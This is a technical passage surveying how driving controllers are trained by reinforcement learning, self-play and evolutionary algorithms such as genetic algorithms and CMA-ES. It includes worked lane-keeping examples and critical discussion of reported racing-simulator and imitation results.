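A controller trained with a reward may still not train on the states it reaches itself. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 both used reinforcement learning to refine their plans, but according to Gao and colleagues they did so from recorded states. The controller could learn which plan scored best from a position the human driver had reached, but not what to do after several of its own mistakes.

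DriveMLP does train on its own states. It uses a standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the controller. Canevaro and colleagues calculate its reward for staying close to the human's recording at every step:

reward = α₃ × exp(−α₁ × d/k) + (1 − α₃) × exp(−α₂ × speed difference)

Here d is the distance to the human's position at that moment, k is how far the human moved in the last step, and the α's are adjustable weights. Dividing by k allows larger position errors at higher speeds. With α₁ = 1 and ten steps a second, a 1 m error gives a position term of 0.61 at 20 m/s but 0.007 at 2 m/s. Removing this division lowered the score on nuPlan with reacting traffic from 86.5 to 47.6.

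The simulated drive ends with a penalty if the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's path. Other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so the human's path is a sensible guide only while the car stays near it. *Rectify, Don't Regret* has the same limitation, but here the controller can find its own way back instead of copying a fixed target.

Canevaro and colleagues reimplemented a version of Waymo's combined approach, which scored 78.1 on the same test, compared with 32.4 for cloning. Most of the 54-point gap between cloning and DriveMLP is due to plain cloning working badly with this simple network. When they adapted three established cloned planners and trained them with the same reward, the adapted planners scored only 1.3, 5.3 and 3.3 points higher than the originals.

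Training DriveMLP took about 112 GPU hours, 4.7 times as much as cloning the same network, even though it received the positions of road users instead of simulated images. For a controller that uses cameras, the simulator would also have to render every view. DAgger is attractive in that case because its labels are easier to learn from than a reward. Reinforcement learning is more useful when nobody can write a good teacher, or when the aim is to drive better than the teacher.

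### Self-play without human actions

*Self-play* drops imitation altogether. Many copies of one controller share a road, and each has to drive among the others as they all improve. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a network of only about 50,000 adjustable numbers this way, with up to 64 copies in each scene. A copy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 each time it collided or left the road.

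After about a day of training on one graphics card, 99.8% of the copies reached their goals in 10,000 scenes not used in training. On average, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Cornelisse and colleagues compare these results with leading imitation-based traffic models, whose vehicles collide in 5% to 6% of scenes. The comparison is not exact, because the self-play controller is given a destination and the imitation models must reproduce human behaviour.

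The streets, starting points and goals still came from Waymo's recordings of real driving, which guaranteed that each goal was reachable within the nine seconds allowed. But the reward did not cover comfort, speed limits or keeping to the correct side of the road, so the controller had no incentive to learn them. Its collision rate is also less impressive over a longer drive, since 0.44% of vehicles colliding in drives of at most nine seconds amounts to one collision per vehicle roughly every half-hour or more often.

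## How evolutionary algorithms search for a controller

Evolutionary algorithms can also train a controller using only a score for each drive, called the *fitness*, with no human actions to copy. A genetic algorithm combines and alters individual candidate controllers. CMA-ES adjusts a probability distribution and draws new candidates from it.

### The steps of a genetic algorithm

Risi and Togelius (2014), in *Neuroevolution in Games*, describe the basic method for neural networks. If the layout of the network is fixed, only its weights have to change, and the algorithm runs as follows:

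1. Encode each candidate by writing its weights in a fixed order as one list of real numbers. Create a *population* of such lists, often with random values.
2. Run a rollout with each candidate, letting it drive for a set time.
3. Calculate its fitness, such as the distance it covered before crashing.
4. Select parents, favouring high fitness. *Truncation selection* keeps the best part of the population, such as the top half. *Tournament selection* repeatedly draws a few candidates at random and picks the best of them.
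5. Cross over the parents' lists, either by taking each weight from one parent or the other or by averaging them.
6. Mutate the children by adding small random numbers to their weights or replacing a few weights entirely.
7. Copy the best one or two candidates into the next generation unchanged. This is *elitism*, and it stops a bad mutation from destroying the best controller so far.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7, typically for hundreds or thousands of generations.

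Crossover can do more harm than good in neural networks. Suppose one network detects left bends with its first hidden neuron and right bends with its second, while an equally good network has them swapped. Averaging their weights blends the two detectors, and the child may drive worse than either parent. Some algorithms therefore use only mutation.

### One generation on the lane-keeping model

The lane-keeping car from earlier is a small test case. Its controller steers by u = −ae − bh, where e is the offset from the lane centre and h is the heading error, so each candidate is a pair of numbers, (a, b). Each trial starts with the car 0.5 m off centre and pointing along the lane. The score is the sum of the squared offsets over the following steps, and lower is better.

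| Candidate (a, b) | Score after 6 steps | Score after 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), never steers | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| (0.02, 0.3), the expert's rule | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| (0.05, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| (0.05, 0) | 0.65 | 2.94 |

With six-step trials, the algorithm selects the two best candidates, (0.05, 0) and (0.05, 0.5), as parents. Averaging them gives the child (0.05, 0.25), which would score 0.67. If mutation then adds 0.01 to a and subtracts 0.05 from b, the child becomes (0.06, 0.2) and scores 0.60, better than either parent. Elitism also carries (0.05, 0) into the next generation.

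But (0.05, 0) is a bad controller. Like a clone trained only on shifted views, it never straightens up, so its swings widen. For small values of a and b, the swings shrink only if b exceeds 2a. With (0.05, 0), they grow about 17-fold over 60 steps (six seconds), which would turn the initial half-metre offset into swings of nearly 9 m.

The six-step trial does not show this because it ends just after the car first crosses the centre. One more step would have put (0.05, 0.5) ahead. After 11 steps the early winner has the worst score of the four, worse even than the controller that never steers. The mutated child happens to be stable, but the six-step score does not measure stability.

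### How CMA-ES differs

CMA-ES stands for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy. Instead of keeping a population from one generation to the next, it keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the weights and samples a fresh set of candidates each time. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the sampling rule:

candidate = m + σ × N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the distribution and σ is the overall step size. N(0, C) is a random vector with mean zero, and the covariance matrix C sets how widely it varies in each direction. After ranking the candidates, the algorithm moves the centre to a weighted average of the best μ of them:

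new m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_μx_μ

The weights add up to 1, and the best candidate, x₁, gets the largest weight. A simple choice is to keep the best half and let the weights fall steadily with rank. For a sample of the four lane-keeping candidates, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, and the new centre would be about (0.05, 0.17).

The update of C is what gives the method its name. In its basic form it is:

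new C = (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

Each yᵢ is the step from the old centre to a successful candidate, divided by σ. The vector p keeps a running record of the centre's recent moves, and c₁ and c_μ control how quickly C changes. The update stretches the distribution along the directions of recent successful steps. In the lane-keeping model, a larger a needs a larger b to stay stable. With long enough trials, the distribution would tend to stretch along that diagonal, so new candidates would usually raise or lower both numbers together. A genetic algorithm that mutates each weight independently cannot learn to coordinate changes in this way.

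CMA-ES also adjusts σ, increasing it when the centre keeps moving in much the same direction, because the steps are then too short, and reducing it when successive moves cancel out. The method needs little manual tuning and is still being developed. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) presents a new software framework for it.

### No gradient, but many drives

Gradient descent on a driving score requires calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the score through the car's movement and every later sensor reading, which many simulators cannot do. For some scores, this gradient would also be useless. If a drive scores 1 without a crash and 0 with one, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

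Evolutionary methods avoid this problem because they need only the final scores, and CMA-ES uses only their ranking. The car and simulator can therefore include collisions, gear changes or hand-written rules. The drives within a generation are also independent, so they can run in parallel.

Evolutionary algorithms need a large number of drives, and that number rises with the number of weights. A random step in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the direction of fastest improvement. That is 71% with two weights, 3.4% with 867, and less than 0.1% with the 1.4 million or so in Kieto's cloned network. Even on a simple bowl-shaped problem, the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to n, an increase that gradient descent avoids.

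Storing C is also a problem for CMA-ES, because the matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n weights. For 867 weights that is about 376,000 numbers, but for Kieto's network it would be about 920 billion. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) puts the practical range of direct evolution at hundreds or thousands of weights, not millions.

### Evolving racing drivers from a few inputs

Racing games suit these methods because they are fast to simulate and easy to score. In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas (2005) compared five controller designs on a simulated radio-controlled car. They used mutation without crossover. In each generation they replaced the worse half of 100 candidates with copies of the better half, then mutated all but the two best. Fitness was the number of aim points the car reached in order within 500 time steps, plus partial progress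 to the next. The track had five aim points, so a score of 15 meant three laps.

The table shows the average best score from ten runs of each design:

| Controller | What it received | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 500 actions | Nothing | 2.23 | 1.36 |
| Neural network | Elapsed time | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| Preferred speed and direction for each patch of track | Position, speed, orientation | 1.16 | 0.16 |
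| Neural network | Position, velocity, speed, orientation | 2.94 | 1.84 |
| Neural network | Speed, distances to walls, direction of the next aim point | 13.59 | 12.40 |

Only the network with car-centred inputs learned to race well. The network that received map coordinates could locate the car, but it would have had to learn where the walls were around every position. With car-centred inputs, two similar left bends give the network similar inputs wherever they are on the track.

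The list of actions failed for a different reason. It could in principle represent a perfect lap from a fixed start, but an early improvement, such as accelerating sooner, makes every later action come too late, so the total score usually falls. A design's ability to improve through small changes therefore matters as much as what it can represent.

The best evolved driver scored 16.04. Ten conference delegates each tried the game several times; their best scores averaged 11.86, and the highest was 15.97. The evolved driver had practised far more on that track than the delegates had.

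A more recent study, *Neural network-based vehicle control in simulated environments using real-coded genetic algorithms* (2025), evolves the weights and biases of a network that drives from sensor data. It uses tournament selection, a mutation operator for real numbers and *simulated binary crossover*, which places two children symmetrically around the parents' average. Parents with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 might produce 0.25 and 0.55, or 0.16 and 0.64, so the children can fall slightly outside the parents' range. The study reports that performance in simulation was comparable to that of human operators. This shows that the method can find a competent driver, but the comparison also depends on how much practice the human operators had.

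Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, compared five evolutionary algorithms in the racing simulator TORCS. The controller's 12 inputs included speed, distance from the track edges and the curvature of the current and next stretches of track. Each algorithm had a budget of a million test drives and ran 20 times. These are the scores of the best controller from each, based on distance covered with penalties for leaving the track and spinning:

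| Driver | Score |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 5,078 |
| xNES, a close relative of CMA-ES | 5,047 |
| sNES, a simplified version of xNES | 4,919 |
| Simple evolution strategy (mutation and selection) | 4,861 |
| Inferno, the best hand-written driver | 4,659 |
| NEAT, which also evolves the network's layout | 4,581 |

CMA-ES and xNES were reliably better than the other three algorithms across the 20 runs. Beating Inferno by 9% is impressive because Inferno had a full description of the circuit and planned a racing line in advance. But the evolved controllers had trained on the test circuit, so the result shows fast driving on one track rather than general skill.

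### Evolving drivers that use images

Controllers that use camera images normally need large networks, which have too many weights to evolve directly. One way around this is to evolve a short description of the weights. In *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013) evolved a small set of coefficients for each weight matrix and used a Fourier-type transform to turn them into the full matrix, much as a compressed picture is decoded.

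A simplified version with two coefficients and four weights shows how this works:

w_k = c₀ + c₁ cos(π(k + ½)/4), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

With c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, the weights are 1.46, 1.19, 0.81 and 0.54. The same two coefficients could generate 4,000 weights. *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution* (2012) illustrates that one short list of coefficients can produce networks of several sizes.

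Koutnik and colleagues evolved networks with over a million weights that drove around a TORCS track using video from the driver's viewpoint. According to *On Learning to Think* (2015), the networks learned vision and control from scratch, with no separately trained vision system. *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (2013) calls the work the first known attempt to drive in TORCS by vision. The method generates each weight matrix from a few coefficients, which cannot produce an arbitrary matrix, so it depends on good weights forming smooth patterns.

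In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained two large networks with gradient descent and a small controller with evolution. They recorded 10,000 drives with random actions in CarRacing, a game that generates a new random track for each drive. One network, with 4.3 million weights, learned to compress each image into 32 numbers. The second, with 422,000 weights, learned to predict the next compressed image and supplied the controller with 256 more numbers from its memory. Neither network received the game's score.

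The controller calculated steering, acceleration and braking as weighted sums of these 288 features, squashed into the allowed ranges. Including one constant per output, it had 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 weights. CMA-ES evolved them with 64 candidates per generation, each driving on 16 random tracks. After 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million drives, the best controller averaged just over 900 points, the level at which the game counts as solved.

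| Controller | Score over 100 tracks |
|---|---|
| Earlier reinforcement learning methods | 343 to 652 |
| Best previous entry on the public leaderboard | 838 |
| CMA-ES, image features only | 632 |
| CMA-ES, image features and an extra layer | 788 |
| CMA-ES, image and memory features | 906 |

The features seem to have mattered more than the search method. With image features alone, CMA-ES did no better than the best earlier reinforcement learning method. Adding the memory features also cut the standard deviation between tracks from 251 points to 21.

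In *Vision-Based Autonomous Driving* (2020), Baheri, Kolmanovsky and colleagues applied the same design to lane keeping in CARLA. They trained the feature networks on five hours of human driving, then used CMA-ES to optimise a single-layer controller's driving score. On straight routes in a new town, the evolved controller completed 98% of drives, compared with 97% for a controller trained by imitation and 74% for one trained by reinforcement learning. When the weather was also new, the completion rates fell to 88%, 80% and 68%.

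These results come from 50 routes per condition, so a one-point gap is not evidence of a difference, and an eight-point gap could be chance. Baheri and colleagues emphasise that their method used five hours of data while imitation used 14 hours, but that comparison leaves out the drives CMA-ES needed to score its candidates.

### When the fitness rewards the wrong thing

An evolutionary algorithm can find ways to raise a controller's score that its designers did not intend. One of Togelius and Lucas's map-coordinate controllers scored over 6, about twice the average for its type, by driving into the walled box in the middle of the track. There it got close enough to some aim points to be credited with progress without going round the wall.

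A longer trial would show that the winner in the lane-keeping example is unstable, but the score would still reward unrealistically sharp steering. The controller (0.5, 2) achieves the lowest possible score, 0.25, by returning the car to the centre in two steps, which requires turning it by 14° in a tenth of a second. At 20 m/s, this produces a sideways acceleration of about 50 m/s², or five times gravity, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. Penalising sharp steering or modelling the limits of tyre grip would correct this fault.

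A designer can also make the reward conditional. In *Application of Neuroevolution in Autonomous Cars*, Sainath, Vignesh and colleagues (2020) scored simulated cars by distance travelled, but counted the distance only while the car was moving within 10° of the direction it was pointing, so that cars couldn't earn points while sliding. More specific demands can slow the search. They found that cars took far more generations to learn when the fitness also favoured a certain cornering style or speed.

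When there are several goals, the size of each reward sets their priority. O'Connor, Lorentzen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies*, evolved racing controllers for a spacecraft game with this fitness:

fitness = C^1.1 + min(B, 50) + (T + 75)^1.2

C is the percentage of the lap completed, B is a bonus for speed, and T is the number of seconds by which the craft beat a target time. The last term applies only if the craft finishes. Completing half the lap earns 74 points, completing all of it earns 158, and finishing exactly on the target time adds another 178. Because B is capped, a fast craft that crashes early cannot outscore a slow one that finishes. In all five runs, the controllers first learned to finish, then cut their lap times by an average of 27% from one starting point and 22% from the other.

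Even a sensible fitness function can give misleading results if the simulator is wrong. In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber evolved a controller inside a learned simulator of a shooting game, where the goal was to survive as long as possible. In the least random version of the simulator, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of 2,100, because the simulated monsters did not fire. In the real game it lasted 193 steps, slightly fewer than a controller acting at random. Adding randomness to the simulator made such flaws harder to exploit, and with the best setting the controller survived 1,092 steps in the real game. This is a reason to test a winning driving controller in a second simulator, and to watch its drives as well as check its score.

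### Noisy fitness

A candidate's score also depends on luck. Suppose 64 equally good controllers each drive one random track, and scores vary from track to track with a standard deviation of 100 points. The best of the 64 will typically score about 230 points above average. Averaging each candidate's score over 16 tracks reduces this gap to about 60 points but requires 16 times as many runs.

Pagliuca and Nolfi recommend testing every candidate in a generation under the same conditions, so that none scores higher just because it got an easier track. Candidates that survive unchanged should drive again in later generations, because otherwise elitism can preserve a lucky score indefinitely. The final test should compare the best candidates from every generation on new drives not used for selection, because the best controller of a run sometimes appeared well before the end in Pagliuca and Nolfi's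 experiments.

Testing each candidate on more drives does not always give better results. Pagliuca and Nolfi tested this on a cart balancing two poles. They fixed the total number of trials, so more trials per candidate meant fewer generations. CMA-ES scored 0.13 with one trial per candidate, 0.46 with 20, 0.50 with 200 and 0.41 with 1,000. For the car race, they used three drives per candidate during evolution and 25 for the final test.

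### Overfitting to one track

If the conditions never change, evolution can find a controller that works only in those conditions. In Togelius and Lucas's comparison, a network whose only input was the elapsed time learned, from a fixed start, to bounce off the walls at the right angle to get a little more than halfway round. When the starting position varied, evolution found no such trick, and the average score fell from 2.72 to 0.17.

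Varying the start is therefore a simple first precaution. O'Connor and colleagues summed the fitness from two starting points, one before a left turn and one before a right turn, so that candidates could not specialise in the first corner. Pagliuca and Nolfi changed the starting conditions during evolution. In the pole-balancing task, CMA-ES scored 0.36 with the same 20 starts throughout, 0.57 when they changed every 25 generations and 0.46 when they changed every generation. A moderate rate gives the algorithm time to improve before the test changes. The best rate depends on the algorithm, since xNES did about equally well at every rate above zero.

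Testing whether a controller can drive on other circuits requires several training tracks and a separate set of test tracks, because new starting points on the same circuit cannot show this. Researchers at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, evolved a racing controller first to learn basic driving, then to cope with different tracks, and finally to remove its remaining faults. It evolved on three asphalt tracks but could also drive on city and mountain tracks and on surfaces such as sand. It came third in a 2013 simulated racing championship.

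## Evolving a controller toward recorded human driving

Recorded human driving can also guide an evolutionary search. Whether this helps with distribution shift depends on what the fitness measures. It can measure how well each candidate predicts the human's actions in the recorded data, or the outcome when the candidate itself drives.

### Offline fitness and rollout fitness

Prediction-based offline fitness is the cloning loss with its sign reversed. Evolution and gradient descent therefore optimise the same objective, so switching between them does not address distribution shift. In the lane-keeping example, the three clones share a small steering fault and have the same offline fitness, so selecting on that fitness does not favour the one that steers back to the centre.

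Fitness based on rollouts compares whole drives:

rollout fitness = −(difference between the candidate's drive and the human's)

The difference might be measured in progress, speed or position on the road. Rollout fitness ranks the three clones correctly, because only the one that steers back stays close to the human's path. The clone that brakes whenever its speed is zero would also score poorly, because it never leaves the traffic light.

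A rollout reveals only the faults that come up during it. If the three clones had no steering fault and started exactly in the centre, all would drive straight ahead and score the same. Varied starting positions or noisy sensors make such ties less likely.

Offline fitness takes much less computation than scoring in a simulator, since each candidate needs only one pass through the recordings. But gradient descent can usually optimize offline fitness faster than evolution can. Evolving a controller this way makes most sense when there are only a few parameters to adjust, or when they have no useful gradient, such as the number of layers in a network.

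### Imitating five players of a racing game

Togelius, De Nardi and Lucas (2007), in *Towards automatic personalised content creation for racing games*, tried both approaches on the same problem. They wanted a software stand-in for each player that could test thousands of generated tracks and find ones the player would enjoy. The game simulated a toy radio-controlled car that could skid and bounce off walls. The controller received the car's speed, the direction of the next waypoint and ten distances to the walls, all with a little noise, and chose among nine combinations of the arrow keys.

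The first controllers were trained by supervised learning on logs of people driving test tracks. One kind was a neural network, and the other used *nearest neighbour*, which looks up the recorded situation most like the current one and repeats what the driver did there. Both kinds rarely completed a lap.

The nearest-neighbour controllers copied the player's style almost perfectly until the game's small random disturbances put the car in a situation unlike any in the recordings, and then they crashed. A poor fit to the recordings therefore did not cause these crashes. None of the controllers could recover from a crash, because the players had not crashed during recording.

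DAgger and noise during recording both add the missing situations, so Togelius and colleagues were too pessimistic in considering this problem unavoidable when fitting actions directly. But a player will put up with only a few laps of recording, and DAgger would also need the player to label the controller's mistakes. The developers of the commercial game *Forza Motorsport* had dealt with the problem by limiting the track shapes allowed in the game, recording the player's line through each possible segment, and adding a hand-written routine for recovering from crashes.

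The approach that worked began with a controller that could already drive. An earlier evolutionary search had produced it by rewarding robust driving on many different tracks. Togelius and colleagues then evolved it further to drive like each player.

They built a test track with two long straights, a long smooth curve and a series of sharp turns, and placed 30 waypoints along it. Each time a player passed a waypoint, the software recorded the car's speed and how far to the side of the waypoint it was. This reduced a player's driving to 60 numbers, plus the total progress made in 1,500 time steps. Candidates drove the same track, and a method called *Cascading Elitism* selected among them in three cuts:

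| Candidates kept | Compared with the player on |
|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | Number of waypoints passed in 1,500 steps |
| 30 of those 50 | Speed at each waypoint |
| 20 of those 30 | Sideways position at each waypoint |

The algorithm then made four copies of each of the 20 survivors and mutated the copies, which brought the population back to 100.

The order of the cuts sets the priorities. A candidate that follows the player's line perfectly is still eliminated if 50 others match the player's progress better. Unlike a weighted sum, this method doesn't require deciding how many pixels of sideways error are worth one waypoint of progress. The sizes of the cuts also matter, because if two goals conflicted completely, the second cut would keep the survivors that did worst on the first goal. Togelius and colleagues tuned the proportions by hand.

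After 50 generations, the controllers closely matched the players' total progress, which ranged from 1.31 to 2.59 laps. Their speed and sideways position also moved closer to the players', but differences remained at most waypoints. Some of the players' habits were still recognisable. The controller modelled on Togelius drove very fast on the straights, kept close to the wall in the long curve and hit the wall at the first sharp turn. The one modelled on the most careful player drove slowly and steadily along the middle of the track.

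The starting controller already drove about as fast as one good driver, so it needed little change in speed to match that player's total progress. Matching the slowest player's total progress is more impressive, because the controller had to become much slower.

The study shows that rollout fitness can produce a controller that stays on the track and broadly resembles a particular person's driving. The controller did not reproduce the person's individual actions, which the fitness did not measure. The resemblance was reported on the same track the controllers evolved on, so it does not show how each player would have driven a new one.

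### Starting from a controller that can already drive

The robust starting controller probably contributed much to the result in that study. Togelius's (2007) doctoral thesis on the same racing game, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*, provides some support for this. Controllers that first evolved general driving skills and then specialised in one track scored higher on it than controllers evolved for that track from the beginning. On some tracks, only the first kind could drive at all.

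Evolution can also start from a cloned controller. In *Evolutionary Optimization of a Neural Network Controller for Car Racing Simulation*, Galanopoulos, Athanasiadis and Tefas (2012) trained neural networks to copy rule-based drivers in the TORCS racing simulator, then used a genetic algorithm to adapt the networks to a given track. Fitness measured performance on the track, not similarity to the original driver. They tested the controllers on several tracks and report that the networks drove more smoothly than the rule-based drivers and that evolution improved the networks' performance.

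The experts in that study were programs, whose actions are more consistent than a person's. Cloning first and then evolving should still suit human recordings, because cloning gets the network close to competent driving and evolution then corrects faults that appear only in rollouts. But if the fitness rewards only performance, nothing keeps the controller close to how the person drove. For example, if cutting corners is faster, evolution will favour it even where the person took the corners cautiously.

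Rollouts also need a simulator that responds like the real car. Togelius's thesis describes an experiment with a radio-controlled car in which researchers used supervised learning to model the car's movement instead of the driver's behaviour. They fitted several models using different learning algorithms, then evolved controllers using all of them. A controller that exploited an error in one model would usually do badly in the others. The evolved controllers could drive the real car.

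### Rewarding good driving and resemblance together

In *Robust player imitation using multiobjective evolution* (2009), van Hoorn, Togelius and colleagues evolved controllers in a modern racing game with two kinds of objective, one rewarding progress around the track and the other rewarding similarity to recorded human driving. They argued that earlier methods either failed in new surroundings and with noisy sensors, or did not reproduce human behaviour in enough detail.

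A *multiobjective* algorithm can treat such goals separately, without combining them into one number, and keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all of them. Suppose controller A laps in 80 seconds with a style difference of 0.30, B in 85 seconds with 0.20, and C in 88 seconds with 0.25. B is faster and more similar to the player than C, so the algorithm discards C. It keeps A and B because A is faster and B is more similar. A designer can then choose from a range of controllers, whereas Cascading Elitism fixes the priorities in advance.

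Liao (2013), in *Techniques of Driving Style Imitation in Simulated Car Racing Games*, reviews a study of this type. In that study, adding the imitation objective clearly reduced the difference between the controller's commands and the human's in the same situations, and human judges could tell aggressive styles from cautious ones. Liao points out that such evaluations do not separate one person's habits from those most drivers share, such as slowing down before a sharp bend.

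Liao's own method uses both offline and rollout fitness. It starts with a rule-based controller for TORCS that has about twenty adjustable numbers, such as the target speed when the road ahead is clear. A genetic algorithm tunes these numbers to minimise the difference between the controller's commands and the recorded driver's, given the same inputs. Evolving on offline fitness is practical because there are so few numbers to adjust.

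A nearest-neighbour component plans further ahead by comparing the upcoming bends with those in the recordings and setting a target speed and position from the closest matches. The final command is a weighted average, with more weight on the rules when the car needs to react quickly and more on the nearest-neighbour targets on open road.

The controller then drives a track that was not in its training data, and a multiobjective algorithm adjusts it to reduce both its lap time and its difference in style from the recorded player. To measure that difference, Liao built a *style evaluator* from the player's recordings on other tracks. It estimates how closely a new drive resembles the player's. Togelius and colleagues' waypoint comparison would not work here because it needs a recording of the player on the same track.

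When the target driver was Berniw, a nearly optimal program included with TORCS, the adapted controllers followed similar lines and were 4% to 14% slower on difficult new tracks. The controllers could practise on each track during adaptation, so the result shows that they can adapt to a new track without losing the driving style. It does not show that they drive well without practising on the track first.

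Imitating people was harder. Liao notes that clones of human players in earlier studies often crashed so frequently that they were very slow. Restricting the controller to robust driving styles largely prevented crashes and kept some of each player's traits, but it limited how freely the controller could imitate them. Liao's data preparation may have added to the difficulty. To keep crashes out of the training data, Liao removed every row recorded off the track or in reverse, which also removed examples of the driver getting back on the track.

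*Driving style imitation in simulated car racing using style evaluators* (Wang and Liaw, 2014) develops the same approach with players who drove naturally instead of following instructions to be cautious or aggressive. The resulting controllers showed evidence of the individual players' traits. Reproducing such traits is a more demanding test than separating two exaggerated styles.

### When one early mistake dominates the score

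Comparing a whole rollout with a human's can be misleading if the controller gets stuck early on. Its distance from the human then keeps growing, even if it would have handled everything later perfectly. Ortega, Shaker and colleagues (2012), in *Imitating human playing styles in Super Mario Bros*, solved this for a platform game by moving the character back to the human's position whenever the two were more than 200 pixels apart. They then averaged this error over all the levels played:

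error = 100 × R + D

R is the number of resets, scaled from 0 to 10, and D is the average distance from the human, scaled from 0 to 50. Resets dominate the score, much as a safety driver's interventions would on a road, and D mainly separates candidates with similar numbers of resets.

The evolved network came closer to the human players on the error measure than any other controller tested, including one trained by ordinary supervised learning. Human spectators also judged it the most human-like. Their judgement is the stronger evidence, because the network was evolved using the error measure as its fitness function.

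The same fitness function could work for a car, although Ortega and colleagues tested it only on the platform game. Each reset would return the car to a state the human had reached, so the score would measure how often the car drifted too far but not whether it could have recovered. A tight limit on drift would make rollout fitness more like an offline test, while a loose one would let the car spend longer in states where the human's position is no longer a sensible target.

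### Fitting a car-following model to 80 seconds of driving

Evolution can work with very little human data when the controller already contains much of the knowledge it needs. Wei, Dolan and Litkouhi (2010), in *A Learning-Based Autonomous Driver*, used a genetic algorithm to fit a model of how a person follows another car at low speed. The model predicts how traffic will develop and evaluates the outcomes with a cost function. The algorithm adjusted the model to do both more as a human driver would.

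The training data consisted of only 80 seconds of human driving, all at under 30 miles an hour (48 km/h). Learning was offline, but the controller was also tested by letting it drive. After fitting, it followed other cars more like a human driver, and it drove robustly in a 120 km simulation that included situations absent from the training data.

At an average of 48 km/h, that simulation would have lasted two and a half hours, more than 100 times as long as the recording. A general-purpose network trained on 80 seconds of driving would probably not do as well. Here the prediction and cost function probably kept the behaviour sensible in new situations, while the human data only adjusted the trade-offs. For example, a cost function that penalises short gaps will make a car brake for a slower vehicle even if the recording contains no hard braking. The study therefore supports giving a controller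 a good structure more than it supports using genetic algorithms to solve distribution shift. It also covers only car following, a much narrower task than driving on a road with junctions.

### Evolving a steering network on recorded images

Neural networks that steer from camera images have far more parameters to adjust. In *Optimizing Steering Angle Prediction in Self-Driving Vehicles Using Evolutionary Convolutional Neural Networks*, Khawaldeh, Mora and Faris (2024) tried a genetic algorithm on a network of PilotNet's design. They measured fitness offline, as the squared error between the network's steering and a human's in the Udacity driving simulator. The search ran for 50 generations of 32 candidates each.

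The best network evolved from random weights had an error of 0.1417, compared with 0.0745 for the best network trained by gradient descent. Evolution from scratch barely improved on the weakest of the eight gradient methods, which reached an error of 0.1480 and produced a network that never changed its steering angle when it drove.

The search tried at most about 1,600 candidates, which is few for a network of this size. Its mutations also replaced weights with random values between 0 and 1, although a trained network normally needs many negative weights. A better-designed algorithm would probably have done better, but it would still have been competing with gradient descent, which suits this problem.

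Khawaldeh and colleagues then started the search from networks that gradient descent had already trained. They used networks from three common variants of gradient descent, named Adam, Nadam and RMSprop. Evolution reduced the error slightly in each case. The table shows how the evolved networks drove on the track where the human had been recorded:

| Starting networks trained with | Steering error after evolution | Distance driven |
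|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0752 | Three laps |
| Nadam | 0.0747 | Three laps |
| RMSprop | 0.0709 | 863 m, less than one lap |

The network with the lowest error was the only one of the three that failed to finish, so a search guided by offline fitness would have selected the worst driver.

Khawaldeh and colleagues also tested the networks on a harder track that none of them had trained on. They did this for networks trained on the original 25 minutes of driving and for others trained on a larger set of about an hour, which included more of the steering angles that had been rare:

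| Training | Original recordings | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 118 m | Three laps, leaving the track once |
| Adam, then evolution | 309 m | Three laps |
| Nadam | 80 m | 27 m |
| Nadam, then evolution | 330 m | 111 m |
| RMSprop | 238 m | 287 m |
| RMSprop, then evolution | 250 m | 778 m |

The evolved version did better in all six comparisons, but the table has only one drive for each network, and some of the benefit may come from choosing among 32 trained networks. Khawaldeh and colleagues also did not test whether continuing gradient descent for the same computing time would have worked as well.

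The larger set of recordings seems to have helped more than evolution did. Trained by Adam without evolution, the controller drove 118 m after learning from the original set and three full laps after learning from the larger one. Its steering error was higher on the larger set because that set contained harder examples, so comparing the two errors alone would have wrongly suggested that the controller had become worse.

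### Evolving the layout of a network

A genetic algorithm can also choose a network's layout while gradient descent trains the weights. This avoids evolving hundreds of thousands of weights, and it uses the genetic algorithm for decisions such as whether to add a layer, which have no simple gradient. However, each candidate network has to be trained before it can be scored.

*Genetic Optimization for Self-Driving Vehicles Based on Automated Behavior Cloning* applies this idea to images from a front camera and an experienced driver's steering. Its automatically designed network had higher classification accuracy than four hand-tuned networks and one designed partly by a genetic algorithm. Classification accuracy is measured offline, so this is not evidence that the network drives better. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although a slightly wrong steering angle matters much less on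 the road than turning the wrong way.

Adde, Gianzina and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Evolutionary Multi-Objective Network Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning (EMNAS-RL)*, used rollouts instead. Their simulated cars drove around a three-lane oval, planning paths from camera images in which every pixel was already labelled by object type. They scored the fitness of each candidate network layout on the reward it earned by driving, its number of parameters and the computation it needed. Each layout trained by reinforcement learning for 20 rounds, instead of the usual 300, before the search ranked it.

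The method uses behaviour cloning between generations. The best network of one generation supplied 12,000 pairs of states and actions, and every network in the next generation learned to copy them before continuing with reinforcement learning. The expert was another network, so the method uses no human driving data.

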